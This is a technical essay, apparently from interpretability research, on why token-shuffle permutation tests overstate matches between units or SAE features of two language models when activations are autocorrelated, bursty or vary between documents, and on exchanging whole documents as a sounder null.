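Even a little dependence between tokens can break exchangeability. In *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, Romano and Tirlea (2020) prove that if samples more than some fixed distance apart in a stationary sequence are independent, the sequence is exchangeable only if all of its samples are independent. They also studied permutation tests of whether a sequence correlates with itself one step later, and found that other kinds of dependence in the sequence can push the false positive rate arbitrarily close to 1.

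Putting the rows of both networks into the same random order before the test doesn't help. Each network's rows would then be exchangeable, but a correlation doesn't depend on the rows' shared order, so the observed score and the distribution of replicates would stay the same. The test also requires the two sets of rows to be independent of each other, and they no longer are, because the scrambled rows of both networks still come from the same hidden positions in the text.

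Shuffling within a time series destroys its autocorrelation, which often makes the randomised correlations too weak and false positives too frequent (Yuan and Shou, 2024, *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*). Two slowly varying sequences can both happen to be high for the same 20 tokens, and this one coincidence adds 20 positive products to their correlation. After a shuffle, coincidences occur one token at a time, and the positive and negative products mostly cancel.

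### The variance of a chance correlation

Take two units whose activation sequences $x_t$ and $y_t$ are stationary and independent of each other, and scale both to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Units that read the same text are never strictly independent, so this is an idealisation of two units that respond to unrelated properties of the text. With many tokens, their correlation is close to the average product:

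$$r \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t y_t$$

Its expected value is zero, so its variance is the expected value of $r^2$. Squaring the sum gives a term for every pair of positions $s$ and $t$, and because the two sequences are independent, the expected value of each term is a product of two autocorrelations:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}[x_s x_t]\,\mathbb{E}[y_s y_t] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{t} \rho_x(s-t)\,\rho_y(s-t)$$

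Here $\rho_x(k)$ is the autocorrelation of $x$ at lag $k$. There are $n$ terms with $s = t$, each equal to 1, and $2(n-k)$ terms in which the positions are $k$ apart. Collecting them gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)\right]$$

Dividing $n$ by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would produce the same variance. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces corrections of this kind to the statistician Bartlett, who argued that dependence between observations is a bigger problem for correlations than non-normal data.

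The variance of the shuffled correlation does not include the bracket. Over all possible orders of the tokens, it is exactly $1/(n-1)$, whatever the original autocorrelation was.

### A worked example

Suppose that both units have autocorrelation $0.9^k$ at lag $k$ and that there are 10,000 tokens. This decay is slow for a language model feature, but not extraordinarily so. Luo and colleagues' cosmology feature had a memory coefficient about as high.

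The products $\rho_x(k)\rho_y(k)$ are $0.81^k$, which sum to about 4.26, so the bracket is about 9.5. The 10,000 tokens are therefore equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones. The true standard deviation of the correlation is 0.031, but across the shuffled replicates it is 0.010.

A one-sided test at the 5 percent level sets its threshold at 1.645 shuffled standard deviations, or 0.016. This is about half of a true standard deviation, so the correlation between two unrelated units exceeds it about 30 percent of the time. Stricter thresholds inflate the false positive rate by a larger factor. Shuffled correlations exceed a threshold of about 0.037 once in 10,000 replicates, but correlations between unrelated units exceed it about 11 percent of the time, over a thousand times too often.

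A best-match search needs a stricter threshold. The largest of 10,000 independent normal draws is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above zero. If all the candidates have autocorrelation $0.9^k$, the expected best match of an unrelated unit is near 0.12 in the real data but near 0.04 in the shuffled replicates. The best match exceeds 0.044 in only 5 percent of replicates, but it exceeds that value for practically every unrelated unit in the real data. The error rate therefore rises from 30 percent for one pair to nearly 100 percent for the search.

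The outcome depends on both units in a pair:

| Autocorrelation of the two units | Effective sample size of 10,000 tokens | True standard deviation | False positives at a nominal 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9^k$ and none | 10,000 | 0.010 | 5 percent |
| $0.9^k$ and $0.5^k$ | 3,800 | 0.016 | 16 percent |
| $0.9^k$ and $0.9^k$ | 1,050 | 0.031 | 30 percent |
| $0.99^k$ and $0.99^k$ | 100 | 0.10 | 43 percent |

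The first row shows no inflation because the bracket contains only products, which are all zero if either unit has no autocorrelation. If that unit's activations are also independent from token to token, the shuffle is exact. Reordering the second network's activations changes the pairing in the same way as some reordering of the first's, so only one side needs to be exchangeable. The best-match test is therefore valid for a unit in the first network whose activations are independent from token to token, however slowly the candidates vary. The shuffle is lenient mainly for pairs of slowly varying units, such as two topic features.

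Afyouni and colleagues show the same pattern in brain scans. They correlated the activity of a brain region in one person with that of 114 regions in another person, where no real relationship should exist. With a test that ignored autocorrelation, 40 of the 114 correlations were significant at the 5 percent level. After they corrected the variance for autocorrelation, only three were still significant. The correction greatly reduced the score of a strongly autocorrelated region and barely changed that of a region with almost no autocorrelation.

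More data does not lower the error rate, because the true and shuffled standard deviations shrink together. Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series*, simulated a series and three possible predictors that were autocorrelated but uncorrelated with the series at any moment. In the most affected setting, a classical test that assumes independent samples had a false positive rate of 38 percent with 50 samples and 49 percent with 10,000. They left the ordinary permutation test out of the simulation because, as they show, it behaves like the classical test in large samples.

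### Correlations that fade slowly

The sum in the bracket converges if the decay is exponential, so the inflation approaches a fixed factor. With power-law decay, the sum may not converge. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) models the correlation between tokens in text as a power law in the distance between them, and Luo and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.32 to SAE features in ordinary documents.

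If both units have autocorrelation proportional to $k^{-\beta}$, the products decay as $k^{-2\beta}$. Their sum converges only if $\beta$ is above 1/2. Below 1/2 it grows with the amount of text, roughly as $n^{1-2\beta}$, so that

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \propto n^{-2\beta} \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \mathrm{Var}(r) \propto n^{-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.32$, doubling the number of tokens lowers the true standard deviation by about 20 percent, while the shuffled one falls by 29 percent. Each tenfold increase in tokens makes the shuffled standard deviation too small by a further factor of about 1.5. Collecting more text makes the test worse. (For a single long text, subtracting the sample averages removes a good part of the true variance, about three quarters of it for this exponent, but the rate at which it shrinks is the same.)

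A text collection is not one endless text, however. If documents are independent of each other and $L$ tokens long, products at lags beyond the end of a document contribute nothing, and the bracket becomes

$$1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{L}\right)\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)$$

This depends on the length of the documents and no longer on their number. For documents of 512 tokens and autocorrelation $k^{-0.32}$, which is 1 at lag 1, it is about 35. If the autocorrelation starts at 0.5 instead, it is about 9.5, as in the example with $0.9^k$. A power law in a collection of short documents is therefore no worse than a fairly slow exponential.

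Differences between documents can inflate the variance further. The unit in the earlier example, which is active at random on half of the tokens in French documents (a tenth of the collection), has an autocorrelation of about 0.47 at every lag. For two such units that respond to unrelated topics, the bracket is about 116, so the true standard deviation is about 11 times the shuffled one. Checking only for runs of active tokens could miss this inflation.

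### Adjusting the score instead of the shuffle

Romano and Tirlea repair the permutation test by changing the score. They divide the estimate by its own standard error, computed in a way that allows for autocorrelation, which statisticians call studentising. For two standardised units, let $\hat{c}_k$ be the covariance of the products $x_t y_t$ with the products $k$ tokens later. The adjusted score is

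$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\; r}{\hat{\gamma}}, \qquad \hat{\gamma}^2 = \hat{c}_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{b}\hat{c}_k$$

where $b$ is the largest lag included. The researcher recomputes $\hat{\gamma}$ for every replicate. In the real data it picks up the extra variance due to autocorrelation, and in the shuffled data it comes out near 1. Both scores therefore have approximately the same normal distribution in large samples, and the comparison becomes fair. If the samples really are independent, the test keeps its exact guarantee. In the setting where the classical test had a false positive rate of 49 percent with 10,000 samples, the studentised permutation test had one of 4.9 percent.

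This repair can be less reliable for language model activations. SAE features have heavy tails, and very heavy tails make $\hat{\gamma}$ unreliable. In another simulation by Romano and Tirlea, with extremely heavy-tailed data, the false positive rate was still 11.3 percent with 10,000 samples, although it was falling.

The choice of $b$ also matters. Romano and Tirlea set $b$ to roughly the cube root of the sample size, which is 22 lags for 10,000 tokens. That is plenty for two units with autocorrelation $0.9^k$, but with $0.99^k$ it would capture only about a third of the true variance. Their proof also requires dependence to fade fast enough for the sum in the bracket to converge, which excludes an unbroken power law with an exponent below 1/2.

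### When there are millions of tokens

All of these examples used 10,000 tokens, and matching studies often use far more. Nandan and colleagues used 5 million to compare copies of GPT-2. With that many, a bracket of 9.5 raises the standard deviation of a chance correlation from 0.0004 to 0.0014. The best of 98,304 unrelated candidates would typically reach about 0.006, compared with 0.002 in the shuffled data. Both are far below a cutoff of 0.5. Chance alone would bring the best match near 0.5 only if the 5 million tokens were equivalent to fewer than about 75 independent ones.

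Shuffling tokens independently can be safe with smaller samples too. *SharedSAE* reports a median correlation of 0.44 between SAE features and their best partners in another model's separately trained SAE, measured on 100,000 token positions. If every feature had autocorrelation $0.9^k$ at lag $k$, we would expect the best of 32,768 unrelated candidates to reach a correlation of about 0.04. Correcting the shuffle for autocorrelation would therefore hardly change how we interpret the 0.44.

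This is a good argument for fixed cutoffs and for reporting the size of a correlation, but not for p-values. With 5 million tokens and 98,304 candidates, any best match above about 0.002 would count as significant in a shuffled test at the 5 percent level. Unrelated slow units would pass almost every time. A study that reported the share of units "significantly above a shuffled baseline" could therefore find that nearly all of its slow units match. Rescaling the scores as Gröger and colleagues do is much safer, since an observed correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.499 with the shuffled threshold and 0.497 with a correct one.

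Comparisons between layers have the same problem. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that autocorrelation grows with depth, so the share of units that pass a test against a shuffled null could rise from layer to layer even if the share of true matches did not.

A researcher who studies only part of a large collection may also have little data. If one token in 500 is French, 5 million tokens contain only 10,000 French ones, perhaps in 20 documents. In a sample that small, a search for matching units will find a best match of 0.12 or more by chance alone. Rare features raise a similar problem in the full collection, because they may be active in only a few bursts.

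The defence also assumes that the correlation between unrelated units averages zero, so that only its spread is in doubt. This assumption fails when units share a response to something a researcher wants to discount, such as the two noisy units that both jump at the first token of every sequence. Their correlation is about 0.95 with either 10,000 or 100 million tokens, so using more text would not reveal the problem. The correlations in the shuffled replicates stay near zero because shuffling stops the jumps from coinciding. Such a pair therefore passes both the shuffled test and the cutoff of 0.5.

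## Rare features that fire in bursts

The variance formula gives the spread of chance correlations. For SAE features, which are zero on nearly every token, that spread isn't enough to calculate how often unrelated features reach an extreme correlation, because the chance correlations aren't normally distributed. A rare feature is often active on a run of nearby tokens, called a burst, and two unrelated features can share many active tokens just because their bursts happen to overlap.

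### An example with ten bursts

The following example is calculated, not measured. Two unrelated features, one in each network, are each active on 100 of 100,000 tokens, in 10 bursts of 10 tokens, each starting at a random place. Activations are 1 inside a burst and 0 elsewhere, and the second network has 16,384 such features to search. This activation rate is typical. The SAEs that Luo and colleagues trained have 16,384 features and about 20 active per token, so the average feature is active on 0.12 percent of tokens.

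With activations of 0 and 1, the correlation depends only on the number $k$ of tokens on which both features are active:

$$r = \frac{k/N - p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{k - 0.1}{99.9}, \qquad N = 100{,}000,\; p = 0.001$$

Sharing no tokens gives −0.001, and sharing five gives 0.049.

Take the token shuffle first. Each of the first feature's 100 active tokens has a chance of 0.001 of landing on an active token of the second, so the mean overlap is 0.1 tokens. The overlap approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events:

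$$P(k) \approx e^{-0.1}\,\frac{0.1^k}{k!}$$

This gives a probability of about $7.7 \times 10^{-8}$ for an overlap of five or more. The exact value is $6.3 \times 10^{-8}$, slightly lower because two active tokens can't occupy the same position.

Now keep the bursts whole and place them at random. There are $10 \times 10 = 100$ pairs of bursts, one from each feature. If the two bursts in a pair start $d$ tokens apart, they share $10 - |d|$ tokens, or none if $|d|$ is 10 or more. Adding this up over all offsets gives 100, so the mean overlap is $100 \times 100 / 100{,}000 = 0.1$ tokens, the same as before. But to share at least five tokens, a pair only needs one of the 11 offsets from −5 to 5. The expected number of such pairs is

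$$100 \times \frac{11}{100{,}000} = 0.011$$

and the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-0.011}$, or about 1.1 percent. That is more than 100,000 times the probability under the shuffle.

| Shared tokens | Correlation | Probability under the token shuffle | Probability with bursts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.001 | 90.5 percent | 98.1 percent |
| At least 1 | 0.009 | 9.5 percent | 1.9 percent |
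| At least 2 | 0.019 | 0.46 percent | 1.7 percent |
| At least 3 | 0.029 | 0.015 percent | 1.5 percent |
| At least 5 | 0.049 | $6.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1.1 percent |
| At least 10 | 0.099 | about $10^{-17}$ | 0.11 percent |

Intact bursts overlap less often than scattered tokens do, but each overlap covers about five tokens instead of one. The shuffle counts a single coincidence between two bursts as five pieces of evidence. As with slowly varying units, this happens only if both features are bursty.

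### The search over candidates

If the bursts of all 16,384 candidates are placed independently, about 180 candidates will share five or more tokens with the first feature. The shuffle predicts only about 0.001 because it breaks up the bursts.

Shuffling also lowers the best correlation. In about 85 percent of shuffled replicates, the best candidate shares three tokens with the first feature, a correlation of 0.03. With bursts intact, around 16 candidates have a burst that lines up exactly with one of the first feature's bursts, so the best correlation is almost certain to reach 0.10. Another three or so candidates have two overlapping pairs of bursts, which can raise the best correlation further, usually to no more than 0.15.

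A researcher who compares the best match with shuffled replicates will therefore count almost every such feature as matched. The shuffled best match overlaps on at least four tokens in about 5.5 percent of replicates and on at least five in about 0.1 percent, so an overlap of five has a p-value near 0.001. The real best match overlaps on ten or more tokens, so its p-value is the lowest that the number of replicates allows.

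A correlation of 0.10 would still fall below a cutoff of 0.5, but chance correlations can exceed that cutoff when activity is less evenly spread. Suppose each feature's 100 active tokens form a single burst, as they might if its topic comes up in only one document. Two such bursts share more than half their tokens at 99 of the 100,000 offsets, so about 16 of the 16,384 candidates would correlate above 0.5 by chance.

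Uneven activations have a similar effect. If one of the ten bursts is three times as strong as the others, it contributes half of the feature's total squared activation. Two such features whose strongest bursts line up exactly then correlate at about 0.5, regardless of whether their other bursts overlap. The chance of this is one in 100,000 for a given pair, but the chance of finding at least one such match in a search over 16,384 candidates is about 15 percent.

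### Why correcting the variance is not enough

The variance of the overlap is 0.10 under the shuffle and 0.67 with bursts intact, a ratio of 6.7, as the variance formula predicts. The formula therefore corrects the shuffled standard deviation by multiplying it by 2.6. After this correction, an overlap of five tokens is still six standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would exceed that about once in a billion trials, but the true rate is about one in 90.

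With the corrected standard deviation, the normal approximation is too strict for a single test at the 5 percent level and far too lenient at the levels needed for a search over thousands of candidates. At the 5 percent level, the threshold is two shared tokens, which unrelated features reach 1.7 percent of the time. At the 0.1 percent level, the threshold is three tokens and the true error rate is 1.5 percent. At one in a million, the threshold is four tokens and the true rate is 1.3 percent. The true rate hardly changes because most of the burst pairs that overlap at all share several tokens.

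A z-score, the distance from the replicates' mean in units of their standard deviation, has the same defect. Five shared tokens have a z-score of 15.5 against the token shuffle and 6.0 against randomly placed bursts. Neither z-score can be converted to a probability with a normal table.

Neuroscientists have faced both problems in calcium imaging, where a fluorescent protein lights up when calcium enters a firing neuron. A flash can last for many video frames, so active frames come in runs. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Decoding Behavior From in vivo Calcium Imaging Data*, Etter, Manseau and Williams (2020) recorded about 400 neurons in a mouse running along a track and tested whether each neuron's activity depended on the mouse's position. They marked a neuron as active when its signal was high and rising, which gives a sequence of zeros and ones much like our example.

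They recommend building the null by shifting each neuron's whole sequence in time. They write that randomising every data point often produces data that no real neuron would, and so "inflates the significance value of results". They also advise against z-scores, since shuffled values can't be assumed to be normally distributed. Instead, they count how many of 1,000 shifted replicates exceed the real value.

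### Ties and unstable p-values

Computing a p-value by counting replicates works only if replicates that tie with the real score count against the match. When the null keeps bursts intact, 98.1 percent of replicates for a single pair of features have no overlap. If the real features don't overlap either, every replicate scores at least as high as they do, and the p-value is 1. One shared token lowers the p-value to about 0.019, with no possible values in between, so a test at the 5 percent level has a false positive rate of only 1.9 percent.

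The rule that Etter and colleagues describe counts only replicates greater than the real value. This does little harm when ties are rare, but here it would give every pair with no shared tokens a p-value of about 0.019, so nearly all unrelated pairs would test as significant.

The p-values also vary from run to run. Among 1,000 replicates with bursts intact, an average of 11 share at least five tokens, but a single run could easily have anywhere from 5 to 18. For an overlap of ten tokens, the average is about one replicate, and roughly a third of runs have none. The p-value may be 0.001 on one run and 0.004 on the next. In a search, that difference can determine whether a match is still significant after correction for multiple testing.

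### Counting bursts instead of tokens

One remedy is to merge each burst into a single event and count how many events the two features share. A shared run of five tokens and a shared run of ten then both count as one coincidence.

The studentised score of Romano and Tirlea has nearly the same effect. A longer shared run increases the correlation and its estimated standard error by about the same factor, so the score is close to 1 whether the features share one token or a run of five. Their guarantee holds for large samples, though, and one or two coincidences are a small sample however many tokens there are.

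Merging requires a rule for when a burst ends. *Disentangling synchrony from serial dependency in paired event time series* (2019) compares two measures of coincidence between events on simulated data in which events cluster in time. Event synchronization could not clearly separate real synchrony from the clustering within each series. Event coincidence analysis, which counts events that fall within a set time of each other, was much less affected by this clustering. The paper leaves open whether to set the time scale when defining the events or when comparing them.

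### How bursty are real features?

An unbroken burst of ten tokens is long for an SAE feature. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured average runs of only 1.1 to 1.8 tokens in Gemma 2 2B, and fewer than 1 percent of the features they measured in any layer had average runs longer than 25 tokens. But they measured only the most active features in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, those features are active on 3 to 7 percent of tokens on average, at least 30 times as often as the features in our example. We can't tell from these measurements whether rarer features have longer or shorter runs.

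Even short runs matter. The next table keeps the number of active tokens at 100 and changes only how they are grouped.

| Grouping of the 100 active tokens | Chance of sharing at least 5 | Expected number among 16,384 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 single tokens | $6.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.001 |
| 50 bursts of 2 | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.3 |
| 20 bursts of 5 | 0.43 percent | 70 |
| 10 bursts of 10 | 1.1 percent | 180 |
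| 5 bursts of 20 | 0.77 percent | 130 |
| 1 burst of 100 | 0.19 percent | 31 |

Even bursts of two tokens make the shuffle wrong by a factor of about 250. The chance falls again for the longest bursts because there are fewer of them to overlap, but those that do overlap share more tokens.

Bursts can also have gaps. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's data, 5 to 11 percent of a typical feature's runs are followed by a single inactive token and then another run. An SAE sets weak activations to zero, so a weakly active feature can appear inactive for one token. Merging runs across these gaps made the average run 10 to 44 percent longer, depending on the layer.

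The gaps may be much wider for features that represent concepts. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, note that such features commonly activate at scattered positions across a context, which is one reason they train an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. Scattering makes chance overlaps smaller but doesn't remove the problem. If each burst's ten active tokens lie at random places within a stretch of 50, the chance of sharing at least five tokens drops from 1.1 percent to about 0.06 percent. That is still thousands of times the shuffled figure, and about ten of the 16,384 candidates would share that many tokens by chance.

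### Bursts in the text itself

Words also occur in bursts, so a feature that only detects a topical word will fire in bursts too. In *Beyond word frequency*, Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009) studied 200 million words from an online discussion group about evolution and creationism. "Theory" and "also" were equally common there, each occurring about once in 820 words, but "theory" was far more clustered. They described the gaps between occurrences with a curve whose shape parameter $\beta$ is 1 for a word scattered at random and lower for a burstier one. It was 0.85 for "also" and 0.46 for "theory". Frequency alone therefore doesn't show how bursty a word or feature is. Names and common nouns tended to be burstier than words such as "believe" or "hence".

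*Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) reports Kenneth Church's finding that if a topical word has probability $p$ of appearing once in a text, its probability of appearing twice is about $p/2$, rather than the $p^2$ that independence would give. If $p$ is one in 1,000, the word appears twice in about one text in 2,000 instead of one in a million.

Broader directions of meaning are bursty too. In *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026) represented each word in 28 literary and scientific texts by a fixed vector and found the 20 directions along which each text varied most. They marked the words in the top 5 percent along each direction, much as an SAE feature is active only above a threshold. They measured clustering by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between marked words by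 the average gap. This ratio is about 0.97 for independent events at this rate.

All 560 combinations of text and direction were more clustered than the same text with its words shuffled. In *War and Peace*, a direction running from moral reflection to physical action scored 2.02, compared with 0.97 after shuffling. Each word had the same vector wherever it occurred, so the clustering came entirely from word order. Our ten-burst example would be more clustered, scoring about 4.4, but its events are also much rarer.

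### The same mistake in word counts

Linguists have long compared word frequencies between collections of texts using tests that treat every word as an independent draw. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) shows how this fails for the name "Matilda" in British fiction. The name occurs 408 times in texts by men and 169 times in texts by women, and a chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference. But only 5 of the 409 texts contain the name, and all 408 uses by men are in one of them. A test that resamples whole texts gives a p-value of 0.78.

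They also checked the tests on data with no real difference, by repeatedly splitting 400 texts at random into two halves. On such data, a valid test should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chi-squared test failed this check for 57.6 percent of 3,302 words, including some of the most frequent and evenly distributed words. The test that resamples texts failed for 3.6 percent.

Preserving the gaps between occurrences helped less. *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora using Inter-arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, by Lijffijt, Papapetrou and colleagues, had earlier proposed this method, which builds random texts by drawing gaps from the observed ones. The method failed for 16.3 percent of the words, possibly because neighbouring gaps within a text are correlated. A null that scatters bursts of the right length at random might fail for a similar reason, since bursts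 can cluster in a few documents.

Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, avoids modelling the clustering by permuting whole documents. This requires no assumptions about how words are arranged within a document, but it doesn't solve the problem of having too few documents. In the experiment with random halves, the words for which even the text-level tests failed were rare and concentrated in a few texts. Among words with 20 to 50 occurrences, two of the three text-level tests failed nearly half the time. A feature with 100 active tokens in two or three documents has the same problem.

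## Exchanging whole documents between networks

Mildenberger's idea of permuting whole documents also works as a null for matching units. Document exchange pairs the first network's activations on each document with the second network's activations on a different document. Activations within each document stay in order, so every replicate keeps the bursts and slow drifts of both networks, but the paired activations no longer come from the same text.

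### How the exchange works

Take $n$ documents and cut each to its first $L$ tokens. Run both networks on every document separately, so that a token's position in the context is also its position in the document. Let $X^{(i)}$ and $Y^{(i)}$ be the two networks' activations on document $i$, with $L$ rows each. Then:

1. Compute the best-match scores with $X^{(i)}$ paired with $Y^{(i)}$.
2. Draw a random permutation $\pi$ of the document numbers.
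3. Pair row $t$ of $X^{(i)}$ with row $t$ of $Y^{(\pi(i))}$, using the same $\pi$ for every unit.
4. Compute the scores again, including the search for the maximum.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $K$ times and calculate the p-value as in any permutation test.

For two units scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the correlation in a replicate is

$$r_\pi = \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{L} x_{i,t}\; y_{\pi(i),t}$$

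Each unit keeps its activation rate, bursts, autocorrelation within documents and average activation at each position. Units in the same network also keep their relations to each other. The exchange destroys whatever the two networks shared because of the text, from individual words to topic and language.

On average, a random permutation leaves one document in its original place, however many documents there are. Excluding every permutation that keeps a document in place would leave a set that isn't a group, so Hemerik and Goeman's proof of validity would no longer apply. There is also little need to exclude them, because one true pairing among thousands hardly affects the replicates.

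Documents need equal lengths because every row must have a counterpart. *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, a guide to permutation tests for brain imaging, likewise requires that blocks of observations exchanged as a whole be the same size, with their observations in a consistent order.

### Units that respond to position

The two noisy units that both jump by 100 at the first token of every sequence easily pass a token-shuffle test. Document exchange keeps both jumps on the first row of every document, so all its replicates have correlations of about 0.95, like the real data. The real correlation is one more draw from the same distribution, so the pair passes a test at the 5 percent level only 5 percent of the time.

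The same holds for slower changes along the context. Document exchange does not assume stationarity, since it always pairs a token at position 400 with another token at position 400.

Researchers who record brain activity during speech face a similar problem, because the brain often responds strongly when the audio starts. Crosse, Zuk and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, recommend building the null by randomly pairing brain responses with speech from other trials. They warn that shifting the speech in time doesn't account for a response at the start of every trial and could produce a false positive.

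### Session permutation and trial swapping

Neuroscientists call the method session permutation when they exchange whole recording sessions, and trial swapping when they exchange trials. Harris, in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, describes a version that measures how well neural activity $\mathbf{x}_s$ predicts behaviour $\mathbf{y}_s$ in each of $S$ sessions. The test compares the sum of these measures with sums from permuted sessions:

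$$V = \sum_{s=1}^{S} V(\mathbf{x}_s, \mathbf{y}_s) \qquad\text{against}\qquad V_\pi = \sum_{s=1}^{S} V(\mathbf{x}_s, \mathbf{y}_{\pi(s)})$$

In Harris's simulations, unrelated signals got evenly spread p-values, as they should.

Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of the experiment, rather than across time points within one session. By this definition, each document is one sample, so 5 million tokens in documents of 1,024 tokens give about 4,900 samples. The activations within a document can depend on each other in any way.

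There are $n!$ ways to order $n$ sessions, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/n!$, which is 0.17 for three sessions and 0.04 for four. Harris recommends at least five sessions.

A recent refinement, the permute-match test, eases this limit. Suppose that every $Y_i$ correlates more strongly with its own $X_i$ than with any other $X_j$, which the test calls a perfect match. To see how unlikely this is by chance, hold the $X$ series fixed and let $q_j$ be the probability that an unrelated $Y$ series correlates best with $X_j$. If the $Y$ series are independent draws from one distribution, the probability of a perfect match is

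$$q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n \le \frac{1}{n^n}$$

because probabilities that add up to 1 have their largest product when they are equal. The test gives a p-value of $1/n^n$ for a perfect match in a direction chosen in advance, $2/n^n$ if only the other direction has one, and the ordinary permutation p-value otherwise. Three sessions can then give 0.04, and four can give 0.004. In return, both sets of series must be independent draws, whereas trial swapping only needs one of the two sets to be exchangeable.

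In three videos of zebrafish shoals, for example, the fish swam faster when they were more aligned, and the test gave a p-value of 1/27. Speed in one video was also positively correlated with alignment in another, where no real link was possible. A test that ignored the dependence between video frames could have given a false positive from these correlations.

A text collection has no such shortage, since even ten documents have 3.6 million possible orders. With thousands of documents, only the number of replicates limits the p-value, unless the features are very rare. If two features are each active in only one of 4,900 documents, a random permutation pairs those two documents with probability 1 in 4,900, so even a perfect match between the features can't have a p-value much below 0.0002. If we searched 16,384 such features for a match to a given feature, we would expect about three to be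 active in the same document by chance.

### Variation between documents

Document exchange also preserves differences in a unit's average activation from one document to the next, which a token shuffle destroys. The variance formula shows how much this matters. Let $\lambda_x$ be the share of a unit's variance that lies between documents, and suppose that its deviations from each document's average are independent from token to token. Two different tokens of the same document then have correlation $\lambda_x$, whatever the lag. Putting $\rho_x(k) = \lambda_x$ and $\rho_y(k) = \lambda_y$ into the bracket for documents of length $L$ gives

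$$1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{L}\right)\lambda_x\lambda_y = 1 + (L-1)\,\lambda_x\lambda_y$$

because the weights $1 - k/L$ add up to $(L-1)/2$. This is the factor by which the true variance of a chance correlation exceeds the variance under a token shuffle. With $L = 1{,}024$ and both shares at 0.1, it is about 11.

| Share of variance between documents, for both units | Inflation of the variance, $L = 1{,}024$ | False positives of a token shuffle at a nominal 5 percent |
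|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 6 percent |
| 0.05 | 3.6 | 19 percent |
| 0.1 | 11 | 31 percent |
| 0.3 | 93 | 43 percent |

Economists know this formula from regressions on grouped data. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) describes a study of the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 US states. The regression errors of people in the same state had a correlation of only 0.032. But the variables of interest had the same value for everyone in a state, a share of 1, so the estimated variance was too small by a factor of 13.3. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn that very small correlations within a group can cause large errors if the group is large enough. For language models, this means longer documents make the token shuffle worse.

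Unequal document lengths increase the inflation further. To account for them, Cameron and Miller replace $L - 1$ with $\bar{L} - 1 + \mathrm{Var}(L)/\bar{L}$, where $\bar{L}$ is the average length. If documents average 1,024 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,024, two units with shares of 0.1 have an inflation of about 21, compared with 11 if every document had 1,024 tokens.

The share $\lambda$ is easy to estimate. For a unit with variance 1, the variance of its document averages is about $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/L$, and solving for $\lambda$ removes the part due to noise. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to correct error estimates when several texts come from the same person. The correction for an average contains a single share, so a share of 0.1 in groups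 of 1,024 would inflate the variance of the average about 103 times. The variance of a correlation is inflated less because its formula contains the product of two shares.

*The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives a rough idea of realistic values. It used a model that finds names in text to score 14,041 sentences and recorded which scores fell below a cutoff. This yes-or-no result had a correlation of 0.050 to 0.063 between sentences of the same document, depending on the cutoff. Two units with shares of 0.05 would have an inflation of 3.6. Single tokens probably vary more within a document than whole sentences do, so many units may have lower shares, but topic features could have much higher ones.

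The formula leaves out clustering within documents. In the example with ten bursts of ten tokens, the average correlation between two tokens of the same 1,024-token document is about 0.009, so the formula gives an inflation of 1.08, while the true figure was 6.7. Document exchange accounts for both kinds of dependence. The example's 100,000 tokens make about 98 documents. Of the 100 pairs of bursts, on average about 1.07 start within five tokens of the same position in their documents, and one permutation in 98 aligns the documents of any such pair. The chance of sharing at least five tokens is therefore about 1.1 percent, the same as when we placed whole bursts at random.

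### When documents are not exchangeable

Exchanging documents is valid if the documents are exchangeable, which is plausible for web pages drawn at random but false for adjacent chunks of a book. Harris describes a similar problem with consecutive sessions from one animal. If recording quality and the animal's performance both decline across sessions, neural activity and behaviour will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated.

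Suppose each book in a collection supplies 100 chunks, and that 30 percent of the variance in each unit's chunk averages lies between books. The formula applies again, one level up. For the part of the variance that comes from chunk averages, document exchange gives a value too small by a factor of

$$1 + 99 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \approx 9.9$$

Keeping only one chunk per book solves this, as does moving whole books, provided that each has the same number of chunks.

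Duplicates cause the same problem in an extreme form. If one document appears 50 times among 4,900, two unrelated units that happen to be active on the same tokens in it will coincide in all 50 copies. After an exchange, on average only about 0.5 of the 50 copies is paired with another copy, so the replicates almost never contain such a cluster of coincidences. The simplest remedy is to remove duplicates before the test.

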